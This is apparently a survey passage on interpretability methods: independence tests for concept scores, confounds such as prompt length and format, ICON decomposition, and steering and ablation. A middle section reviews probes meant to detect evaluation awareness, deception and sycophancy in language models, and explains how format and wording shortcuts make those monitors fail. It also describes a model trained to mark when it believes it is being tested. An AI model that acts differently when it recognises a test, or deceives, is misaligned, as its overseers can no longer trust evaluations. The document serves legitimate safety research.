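The hyperbolic tangent keeps κ between −1 and 1. The test then multiplies the wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction at stake. Both v and ρ depend only on data from earlier rounds. If a and b are independent, the swapped pairs are as likely as the originals, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The test rejects independence as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 0.05. Under independence, the probability of ever reaching that threshold is at most α.

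The researcher can therefore check after every round without raising the false positive rate, and can stop early if the dependence is strong. For example, if every round had κ = 0.4 and v = 0.5, wealth would grow by 20% per round and pass 20 after 17 rounds, or 34 inputs. The guarantee holds for any ρ fixed before the new data arrive, so the score could also come from a trained neural network.

Teneggi and Sulam also test whether a concept matters once the other concepts are known. This version replaces the concept's score with a draw from its distribution given the other scores, instead of swapping values. The researcher has to know or estimate that distribution. A third version tests the same thing for a single image.

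On artificial data with known dependences, false positives stayed within the chosen limit, and the tests stopped sooner as the dependence grew stronger. But in the conditional test, a linear kernel never detected the dependence, however strong it was, while a Gaussian kernel did.

A second experiment used a network that counts coloured digits in images. In the training images, the number of red threes depended on some of the other digits but not on blue twos or purple sevens. The test on the network's predictions correctly ranked those two last. With 100 samples, the conditional version wrongly ranked blue twos above green fives, which do affect the number of red threes.

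The largest comparison used eight vision-language models and photographs of animals. For each species, the researchers tested ten attributes that it often has and ten that it lacks. They counted each method's ten top-ranked attributes as important and measured agreement with the labels by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The independence test scored 0.65, the conditional version 0.57, and an existing method based on linear models 0.53. A random ranking would average 0.5, so these results are modest. The labels are also imperfect, because an attribute that a species lacks can still affect the output by lowering it. In a test on single bird photographs, the F1 score was 0.93, but that experiment used human annotations of the concepts instead of scores from the model.

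### Prompt length and shuffling within groups

None of these methods shows whether the dependence comes from the two concepts or from something else that affects both scores. Classifiers readily use such cues. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab used classifiers to compare real photographs with computer-generated ones, those given raw pixels separated the two almost perfectly. This happened however good the generated images looked, because they contained faint checkerboard patterns.

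For concept scores, prompt length could have a similar effect. Suppose half the prompts are short (L = −1) and half are long (L = 1). Let the two concept scores be a = L + e₁ and b = L + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The scores have a correlation of 0.8, although they have only length in common. The ideal scorer labels a pair as matched if a and b have the same sign, and it is right 73% of the time.

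The remedy is to shuffle the b values only among prompts of the same length, in the training set, the test set and the null distribution. Every unmatched pair then comes from two short prompts or two long ones, and the accuracy in this example falls to 50%. This procedure tests whether a and b are independent given length, rather than whether they are independent overall.

In a similar experiment, Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model to pick out the correct continuation of a speech recording, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify speech sounds from the model's representations. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% when the wrong candidates came from other recordings by various speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. Accuracy probably rose because the model could no longer find the right answer by recognising the voice.

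Groups have to be narrow if length varies continuously. If L in the example is normally distributed with variance 1, splitting the prompts at the median length leaves an average correlation of 0.59 within the groups. Ten groups of equal size reduce it to 0.14, which a test with many prompts would still detect. Narrower groups remove more of the effect of length but leave fewer prompts to shuffle within each group.

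Shuffling within groups can also mislead. If a model's concept of "detailed answer" partly includes length, holding length fixed removes some of the entanglement the researcher wanted to measure. Holding length fixed can also create dependence. Suppose prompts are long exactly when they contain code, legal text, or both, and the two occur independently. Among long prompts, those without code must contain legal text, so the two become negatively related.

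### Correlated concepts and ICON decomposition

Besides length, a researcher might need to hold other concepts fixed if they correlate with both scores, but shuffling within groups becomes impractical when there are dozens of them. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) address this in *ICON decomposition* by dividing the variance of a layer's activations among many concepts at once, with a separate share for the variance that none of the concepts explains.

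Their method first uses partial least squares, a form of regression suited to high-dimensional data, to combine the concepts and the model's target outcome into orthogonal components. It then divides each component's variance among the original concepts, assigning any variance that several concepts share to the strongest contributor. A concept that merely correlates with an important one should therefore get little credit.

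In simulated images with known answers, the researchers raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6. The importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant concepts rose 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON gave them stayed almost constant. ICON also had the lowest error in the two internal layers they examined, though a standard regression measure did slightly better on the model's final output.

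The most relevant experiment separates the effect of the data from that of the model. Rane and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions, then tested it on images to which they had added an artifact absent from its training data, the dark circular edge of a microscope lens. Across nine test sets, they raised the correlation between the artifact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the network stayed the same, the linear probe's score for the artifact in the last two layers rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts. ICON's score stayed below 1%. When they trained other networks on images with the artifact, ICON's score at the output rose to 43% as the artifact became more common in the melanoma images.

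However, ICON can't replace a test for entanglement. If two concepts share a direction, ICON gives the shared variance to the stronger one, which makes the other look unimportant and hides the overlap. The method is also linear, so it would not explain the "country" feature in the puzzle. It is useful here as a warning that a score can rise because of the test data alone.

### Dependence in the dataset and dependence from the model

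The test data can make a pair scorer's results misleading in the same way. For example, the predictions of Teneggi and Sulam's digit-counting network were dependent in the same pattern as the digits in the images. This result confirms that their test works, but it is not evidence that the network entangled digits that were independent in the data.

If the inputs have labels for both concepts, running the test in several ways can narrow down why the scorer beats chance. The table lists four possible causes, using sentiment and tense as the two concepts. "Label groups" are the four combinations of the two labels, and length is assumed to be unrelated to either. Each entry shows whether the scorer should beat chance, given enough data.

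| Cause of the dependence | Original sentences | Equal numbers in each label group | Shuffling within label groups | Shuffling within label and length groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentences are mostly in the past tense | Yes | No | No | No |
| The sentiment score also responds to tense | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Both scores rise with length | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both scores share another part of the activation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

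Shuffling within label groups differs from balancing them in more than strictness. It misses the second cause, a clear case of entanglement, because tense is constant within each group. The balanced test detects this cause but can't distinguish it from an effect of length.

Even the second cause may come from directions fitted on unbalanced examples, as with the neckties in CelebA, so the researcher should fit both directions on balanced sentences. As a further control, the researcher can run the test on a second model that had no chance to learn the suspected link, as Rane and colleagues did with the microscope artifact. If both models receive the same inputs, the dataset alone can't explain a difference in their results. Each model needs its own directions, though, and the probes should be about equally accurate, because noisier scores look less dependent.

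## Prompt format in evaluation-awareness and deception probes

Prompt format is harder to control than prompt length, which is a single number that a researcher can measure and hold fixed. Format includes the layout, the type of task and the wording of the instructions, and these often correlate with the concept being probed. This has caused problems for two kinds of probe that matter for safety, those that detect whether a model recognises a test and those that detect whether it is deceiving someone. Each of these probes measures one concept, but a pair scorer trained on the same examples would be confounded by format in the same way.

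### Benchmark layout and evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, or deployment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are misleading, so researchers have looked for signs of this recognition in activations. They usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real user requests. But most benchmark questions have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and most user requests don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed format with context to make four sets of prompts:

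| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting, with instructions to preserve the task and not mention an evaluation. The benchmark questions were longer than the ShareGPT messages, with a median of 248 characters versus 113, so Devbunova sampled messages to match the questions' lengths. This left 1,076 prompts in each of those two sets.

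The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at ten layers between 8 and 31. Standard training used only the original benchmark questions and original ShareGPT messages. Paired training used all four sets, with a fifth of the prompts kept for testing. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard training | Paired training |
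|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual lines | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The error rate on the rewritten requests hardly varied with depth. In the five layers with published results, it was 94.3 to 94.6% after standard training and 4.8 to 7.2% after paired training.

A simple model explains the standard probe's errors. Suppose benchmark format moves an activation by a distance f, and an evaluation context moves it by a distance c in a perpendicular direction. In the standard training set the two always occur together, so the difference of means is (f, c). A rewritten request then scores (f² − c²)/2, measured from the midpoint between the classes. The probe therefore labels it as evaluation whenever f is larger than c, even if the activation also represents the context correctly. We can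 conclude from the 94.5% figure that format separates these prompts more strongly than context does, but not whether the model represents context at all. Devbunova also does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent. With equal numbers of prompts in all four sets, format averages out and the difference of means becomes (0, c).

Two further checks support layout as the cause. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in an academic tone but left them free-form, the standard probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation. In the first version of the control set, some rewrites mistakenly contained filled-in answers, and the probe labelled only 55–70% of that version as evaluation. Removing the answers raised the figure to 94–95%, so they had partly hidden the effect of layout.

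Paired training fixed the reliance on layout, but the new probe may not detect evaluation either. It labelled every MuTual line as evaluation, although the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign of a test. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the other prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise the sources, telling MuTual lines from ShareGPT messages and original benchmark questions from DeepSeek's rewrites. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the test could not rule this out. Devbunova also tried the probe on 920 prompts from two new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and it labelled all of them as deployment. A fairer test would take each of the four combinations from a source not used in training.

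### Different wordings of the same concept

The wording of the prompts also affects a probe's direction when the tasks are identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as deployment. Pairing each evaluation wording with each deployment wording gave 36 difference-of-means directions for each of ten small models. Directions built with the same wording from different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different wordings.

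These were all directions for one concept, so a cosine well below 1 is poor evidence that two directions represent different concepts. Changing the deployment wording also reversed the relationship between model size and the evaluation-awareness score across four Qwen2.5 models, from a correlation of 0.94 to one of −0.82.

Noël also examined a standard test set for these probes, which uses synthetic multiple-choice questions as evaluation items and real user requests as deployment items. A classifier that used only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. To find out how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël took the contrastive pairs from an earlier study and randomly chose which side of each pair counted as evaluation, keeping the rest of the procedure the same, including the search for the best layer. The best AUROCs for these directions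 were 70 to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published scores. A pair scorer needs a similar null distribution that keeps the templates and the search over layers and removes only the concept.

### Task type in deception probes

Researchers often train deception probes on instruction pairs. The model's answer is the same factual statement in both halves of a pair, but the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before the conversation) calls for honesty in one half and deception in the other. The probe uses only the first part of the answer, before it is clear whether the statement is true.

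Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. For the baseline probe, they prompted the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. This probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on MASK known facts, a test set from a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. That is worse than chance, since the honest answer got the higher deception score in 62.6% of comparisons between an honest and a deceptive answer. The probe had therefore picked up something related to deception, but with the wrong sign.

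In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the baseline probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

Natarajan and colleagues also cite Levy's (2024) analysis of earlier, similarly built probes, which caught most lies but raised many false alarms. Levy's results suggested that the probes separated factual retrieval from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Natarajan and colleagues' baseline likewise flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. This could happen because an instruction to deceive moves the model from recalling facts to inventing things, and the training examples contain no honest invention to distinguish inventing from deceiving. *Position: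 Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that another set of deception probes often raised false alarms on honest texts with surface features of deception, including sarcasm and recitation.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception. For dishonesty under pressure, the honest prompt was "State the truth even when it's inconvenient or unfavorable." The deceptive one was an instruction to give "the more favorable or convenient answer, even if it's not accurate." This pair raised the AUC on MASK known facts from the baseline's 0.374 to 0.697. Much of that gain came from correcting the sign, since reversing the baseline's scores would have given 0.626.

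| Choice of instruction pair | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen from its test results | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because it comes from picking the best of 16 results after seeing them. Some of the advantage still seems real, since the pair that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets made for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three probes in only eight.

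Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the answer. But the same result would appear if the directions depended on the exact wording of the prompts, as Noël's did. The new pairs still use only factual statements, so their design does not remove the difference between recalling facts and other tasks.

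The correlations between the probes' scores are also hard to interpret. Six of the deception probes had an average correlation of 0.85, which the researchers took as a sign of a shared direction in the model. However, the seven control probes, for unrelated behaviours such as joking and protecting privacy, had correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 with one another. The researchers pooled the scores from ten datasets, so differences in format between the datasets could have raised all these correlations. Computing the correlations within each dataset would be a simple way to check this.

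von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point out that the system prompt alone predicts the label in the training data of several lie detectors. To remove this shortcut in testing, they placed true and false answers under the same system prompt, for example one that tells the model to be a flat-earther. They also built test sets in which truth conflicts with another feature. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that tracks compliance with instructions would therefore rate the false answer as more honest. The other two test sets set truth against the likelihood of the answer and against the beliefs of the model's persona. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests.

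### Matched pairs for three behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They used matched pairs for all three, but the pairs control for different things.

| Behaviour | The same in both halves | Different | Tokens available to the probe |
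|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | An unfinished factual answer | System prompt asking for honesty or deception | The answer |
| High stakes | The general situation | The stakes and the wording | The user's message |
| Sycophancy | The user's false claim | A reply that agrees or gives the correct fact | The reply |

The answers in each deception pair are identical, so the probe cannot use their wording to distinguish them. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on AI Liar, a test set that also keeps the answer the same and changes only the scenario. On Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive answers differ, the best AUROC was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that Roleplaying was harder because it was less like the training data. The high-stakes pairs control wording much less. One prompt includes "Lives are at stake", so a comparison with a word-count classifier would be useful.

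A sycophancy probe might detect only that the reply repeats the user's claim. To discourage this, 29% of the non-sycophantic examples are replies that agree with a user who is right. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test whether the probes still rely on repetition. A probe that detected only repetition would rank 71% of comparisons correctly and tie on the other 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The probes scored 0.928 to 0.976 on test data similar to the training data, so they must have used more than repetition. On arithmetic questions they scored only 0.802 to 0.879, which repetition could largely explain if that set has a similar share of replies that agree with a correct user.

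A more serious confound is that every sycophantic reply in this data is false and every other reply is true. A probe for the truth of the reply could therefore separate the classes perfectly without using the user's claim. The data contains no false replies that contradict the user. Without them, an overlap between this sycophancy direction and a truth direction would be little evidence of how the model represents sycophancy.

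Bajwa and Poesio publish cosines only between five probes for the same behaviour, which differ in how they fit the direction and combine the tokens. These cosines measure how closely the fitting methods agree, not whether deception and sycophancy are entangled. The probes for the three behaviours also come from different layers (12, 20 and 19), so comparing the behaviours would first require refitting the directions at a common layer.

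### Crossing concept with format in a pair scorer

The directions for two unrelated concepts can look similar if their positive examples share a template. Suppose the negative sentences and the past-tense sentences both come from multiple-choice quizzes, while all the contrasting sentences come from ordinary text. Suppose also that sentiment and tense each add a vector of length 1 to the activation, the quiz layout adds one of length 2, and all three vectors are perpendicular. Each difference of means is then the concept's vector plus the layout vector, and the cosine between the two differences is 4/5. If the past-tense sentences came from ordinary text and their contrasts from quizzes, the cosine would be −4/5.

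A trained scorer has the same weakness. If every negative sentence in its training data has the quiz layout and no other sentence does, it can learn to match layouts instead of sentiments, just as other scorers match shared words. It will then give a high score to a negative sentence paired with a past-tense sentence when both have the quiz layout.

The following design is an unpublished proposal that extends Devbunova's four sets to pairs of inputs. The first input in each pair is a negative sentence in the present tense. The second is never negative, but its tense and format vary independently, which gives four kinds of pair. The table shows the average score that each explanation predicts.

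| Explanation | Past, same format | Past, different format | Present, same format | Present, different format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link and no effect of format | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| The scorer matches the format | High | Low | High | Low |
| Negative sentiment and past tense share structure | High | High | Low | Low |
| Both shared structure and format matching | Highest | Medium | Medium | Low |
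| The link appears only within a shared format | High | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose the four averages are 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Changing the tense from present to past adds 0.3 in either format, and matching the format adds 0.4 for either tense. A researcher who had only the first and last kinds of pair would see a difference of 0.7 and might attribute all of it to the concepts.

Both formats should appear equally often as the first input, so that "same format" does not always mean two quiz questions. The researcher should also repeat the test with first inputs that are not negative. If past tense still raises the score by the same amount, the scorer is responding to the second input alone, not to a link between past tense and negative sentiment.

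The same process should produce the sentences for all four combinations. Otherwise the scorer may detect their sources, as Devbunova's paired probe may have done. It's also best to use many templates and keep some out of training. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings, even on favourable assumptions. Shuffling within formats cannot replace the crossed design if the existing data has only one tense in each format.

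### Format as a legitimate cue

However, format can be real evidence of a concept. Multiple-choice questions are more common in tests than in ordinary conversation, so a model that sees four lettered options could reasonably infer that it is being tested. Devbunova's labels record where each request came from, not what the model inferred. If Llama took the rewritten requests for test questions, the standard probe correctly detected that inference even though it misidentified where the requests came from.

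To check whether a model uses the prompt format as evidence of a test or confuses the two, a researcher can keep the format and add information showing that there is no test. If the model uses the format as evidence, its representation of being tested should weaken, while a measure that tracks only the format should stay the same.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on the model's output in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign for questions from MMLU, harmful requests from HarmBench and real user messages from WildChat.

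| Statement in the system prompt | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about the setting | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| This is deployment | 98.3 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| This is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The sign almost disappeared on MMLU questions when the model was told that there was no evaluation, even though the questions kept their format. It also became common on HarmBench, which lacks the multiple-choice layout, when the system prompt described an evaluation. Both results fit the use of format as a cue. The reason for the small effect of the word "deployment" is less clear. Donnelly and colleagues argue that a model in deployment could still be undergoing a test, but strong format cues may instead have outweighed the statement. Training may also have strengthened the link between the sign and format, because the examples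 with the sign came from benchmarks and those without it came from WildChat.

These results concern the model's output. Defending a probe or a pair scorer would require a similar change in the model's activations. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from earlier activations with ten linear probes, and the best had a median AUC of only 0.661 across four datasets. One probe reached 0.931 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but the prompts there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The same probe scored 0.477 on WildChat.

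The equivalent test for a pair scorer would keep both inputs in the same format and vary only the statement telling the model about its setting. The statements should have similar wording and length, and several paraphrases would help rule out a response to particular words such as "not". Format is acting as a cue to the concept if the score follows the model's judgement of whether it is being tested. If the score follows the format even when that judgement changes, the scorer does not distinguish format from the concept.

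Even if probe scores correlated with the model's judgement, that would not show that the model uses the probe direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes separated evaluation from deployment prompts in six models, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layers. But the probe scores correlated at below 0.19 with how clearly the models' outputs showed awareness of a test. Adding the probe direction to the activations still made the models they steered more likely to mention a test, which could not have been predicted from the correlations alone.

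## Steering and ablation as checks on a similarity result

Neither cosines nor pair scores test for causal entanglement. Steering and ablation do, and their results often disagree with the similarity measures.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction v to the activation while the model processes a text:

h′ = h + αv

where v has length 1 and α sets the strength. Directional ablation instead removes whatever the activation already contains along v:

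h′ = h − (v·h)v

Ablation sets the concept score v·h′ to 0, which isn't necessarily a neutral value. If the score averages 10 on ordinary text, this is a large change. Researchers usually steer at one layer but ablate at every layer, since later layers could otherwise restore the component.

Steering along a direction v immediately changes the score along a second direction u, u·h, by α(u·v), and ablating v changes it by −(v·h)(u·v). If the directions are orthogonal, both changes are zero, and any effect on the score along u must arise in later layers. A single ablation may not remove a concept completely, so some researchers repeat it with new directions until no linear classifier can find the concept. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, warns that this can badly damage other concepts with correlated directions.

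### Four concepts under steering

Mueller and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) compared correlational scores with steering on the same features. Their sentences vary in voice, tense, sentiment (three values) and domain (four values), with 11 values in all. The activations came from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Besides probes, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that convert an activation into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstruct the activation from it. Training keeps most of the features at or near zero. The simplest version computes

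f = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of f.

The researchers varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1 in the data used to train the probes and autoencoders. They then tested both methods on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. For one score, they found the feature that correlated best with each concept's value and averaged those correlations. Probes scored highest until the training correlation reached 0.9, although their scores began to fall above 0.5.

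Other scores measure whether each feature predicts only one concept, whether each concept depends on only one feature, and how easily a classifier can recover the concepts. The autoencoders did well on the first and third, but recovering a concept generally took about ten features. These results suggested that steering a feature might have a weak effect on its own concept but should leave the others unchanged.

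To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used probes on the final layer to measure the change in the log odds of every concept value. Steering raised the intended value but also changed many others. The table gives the average selectivity, which is the size of a feature's effect on its intended value divided by the total size of its effects on the values of other concepts.

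| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the largest features) | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

These figures make the individual side effects look larger than they are, because the denominator is the sum of all of them. A feature for the science domain can affect seven values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect is about half the size of the intended effect. At 0.84, it is about a sixth. Raising the training correlation had no consistent effect on selectivity, so unbalanced training data is not the main cause of the side effects.

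### Why correlation and steering disagree

One likely reason is that the two tests use different vectors. The encoder's weights determine a feature's value, but steering adds the decoder's vector to the activation. Garg and colleagues draw the same distinction between probe vectors and representation vectors. A feature can respond only to tense while its decoder vector also contains some sentiment.

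The shift autoencoders support this explanation. Unlike the others, they used the final layer, where the evaluation probes also were, so there were presumably no later layers where the concepts could mix. Their side effects would then have to come from overlap between the steering vectors and the probe vectors.

The evaluation probes may be another source of error. On ordinary sentences, each probe performed at chance on the concepts it was not trained for, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that the probes did not cause the side effects. But setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations unlike those the probes were trained on. Ratings of the generated text would be a useful second measure, but the paper includes only a few examples of steered text. The researchers also steered only autoencoder features, so their results don't show how selective steering with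 the probe directions would be.

Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 between predicted and actual changes. This does not mean that the features affect separate concepts, because if the later layers behave roughly linearly, effects add up even when both features change both concepts.

### Cosine similarity and side effects

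*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared cosine similarity with steering effects for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty. It used difference-of-means directions in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Another language model rated each answer for every behaviour on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50% of the pairs tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

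Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in these effects for held-out behaviours, and the best of its variants explained 23%. Cosine similarity is limited partly because it is symmetric, giving a pair the same score in either order, while the effects often depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

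Ong and colleagues' alternative predicts the effect of behaviour i on behaviour j as

(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering direction, rⱼ is a probe for the other behaviour at a later layer, and W is a matrix trained on ordinary text to predict the later activation from the earlier one. This is a bilinear pair scorer, but its two inputs play different roles, so swapping the behaviours can change the result. It may be the closest published comparison between a learned pair score and causal effects.

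| Method | Rank correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.14–0.28 |
| Bilinear predictor | 0.27–0.39 |
| Agreement between repeated measurements | 0.79–0.91 |

Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, the bilinear predictor got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its scores are therefore informative about causal effects, but a high score for any single pair is still weak evidence.

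A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. Steering tended to make answers more elaborate or more terse, and many behaviours changed together as a result. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the main pattern. An effect that disappears when this pattern is removed would be poor evidence of a specific link between two concepts.

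### Orthogonal directions and later layers

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested whether orthogonal directions stay independent as an activation passes through the model. They studied refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline certain requests. They found one refusal direction by difference of means and used gradient descent to find another orthogonal to it. On 128 prompts, they measured the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer, with and without ablating the other direction.

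Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, though the paper shows the size of the change only as curves. Ablation can have this effect even when the two directions are orthogonal. Suppose a later layer adds 0.8 times the first coordinate to the second, so that the activation (1, 0.5) becomes (1, 1.3). If a researcher ablates the first coordinate before that layer, the activation is (0, 0.5), the layer adds nothing, and the second coordinate stays at 0.5.

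Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, called representational independence. Directions u and v meet it if, at every layer in a chosen set,

cos(h, u) = cos(h₋ᵥ, u) and cos(h, v) = cos(h₋ᵤ, v)

where h₋ᵥ is the activation at that layer when v has been ablated there and in all earlier layers. The definition includes nonlinear and cumulative effects, but it depends on the prompts and applies only to ablation.

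Using cosines also introduces a small distortion, because ablation shortens the activation. If h = (3, 4), its cosine with the second axis is 0.8. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 4) and raises the cosine to 1, although the second coordinate has not changed. The distortion is much smaller when the activation has only a small component along the ablated direction, and is about 2% if their cosine is 0.2. The distortion makes the other direction look stronger, so it cannot explain the weakening that the researchers observed. Comparing the projections u·h and u·h₋ᵥ would avoid the problem.

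The researchers added a penalty for changes in these cosines, which let them find several directions that influenced refusal but barely affected one another's representation. Orthogonal directions therefore differ in how much they interact, and this difference can't be detected from their cosine, which is zero in every case.

Both directions in the first test concerned refusal, so the test did not show entanglement between different concepts. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a test with different behaviours. At each layer, the researchers removed the component of one behaviour's steering vector that lay along the other behaviour's direction. Steering with the modified vector still produced the other behaviour, at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in the three cases tested. A single direction may not capture everything the model uses for a behaviour, so some overlap could remain after the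 removal.

### Many orthogonal directions for one behaviour

Orthogonal directions can have nearly the same effect. In an experiment posted on a web forum, a researcher found more than 800 orthogonal vectors that made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in computer code. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that had this effect when added at layer 8, then used gradient descent to find new vectors, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, that produced a similar activation at layer 16. The experiment was not peer reviewed, and its numerical comparison of outputs used only one prompt.

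The simplest explanation is that all the vectors have a small component along one direction d that causes the model to write code. The squared cosines between d and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors could each have a cosine of 0.035 with d. The new vectors had lengths of about 20, so each could move the activation by 0.7 along d. The original vector would need a cosine of only 0.1 to move it by the same amount.

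Averaging the vectors would preserve this movement of 0.7, but the average of the first 20 produced code only after the researcher multiplied it by √20 to restore its length. The new vectors also lost their effect when scaled down to length 7. The movement therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the large size of the intervention may have mattered.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more limited but better controlled result. Adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment barely changed their effects, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. If the original vector also had length 1, its cosine with the resulting vector was only 0.71.

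### Interventions outside the normal range

Steering can create activations that the model never produces on its own, so its effects may not reveal how the model normally works. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that effective steering vectors in two model–task settings were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activation. Steering at the natural size had little effect.

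In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a network small enough to calculate by hand to show what can go wrong when intervening on activations. Three hidden units receive a four-number activation, and the network assigns the input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the intervention adds the difference between the class averages to the class B activations.

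| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering puts both B activations in class A, but the first gets there only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher looking only at the output would wrongly conclude that steering had used the network's normal route to class A.

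Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the steered activation onto the set of all weighted averages of natural class A activations. In this example, the projection moves both steered activations to the average of the two A activations, which the network does not assign to A. This removes the false effect through unit 3, but it also removes the effect through unit 1, which is active for a natural input. So an effect can disappear after this projection without being artificial.

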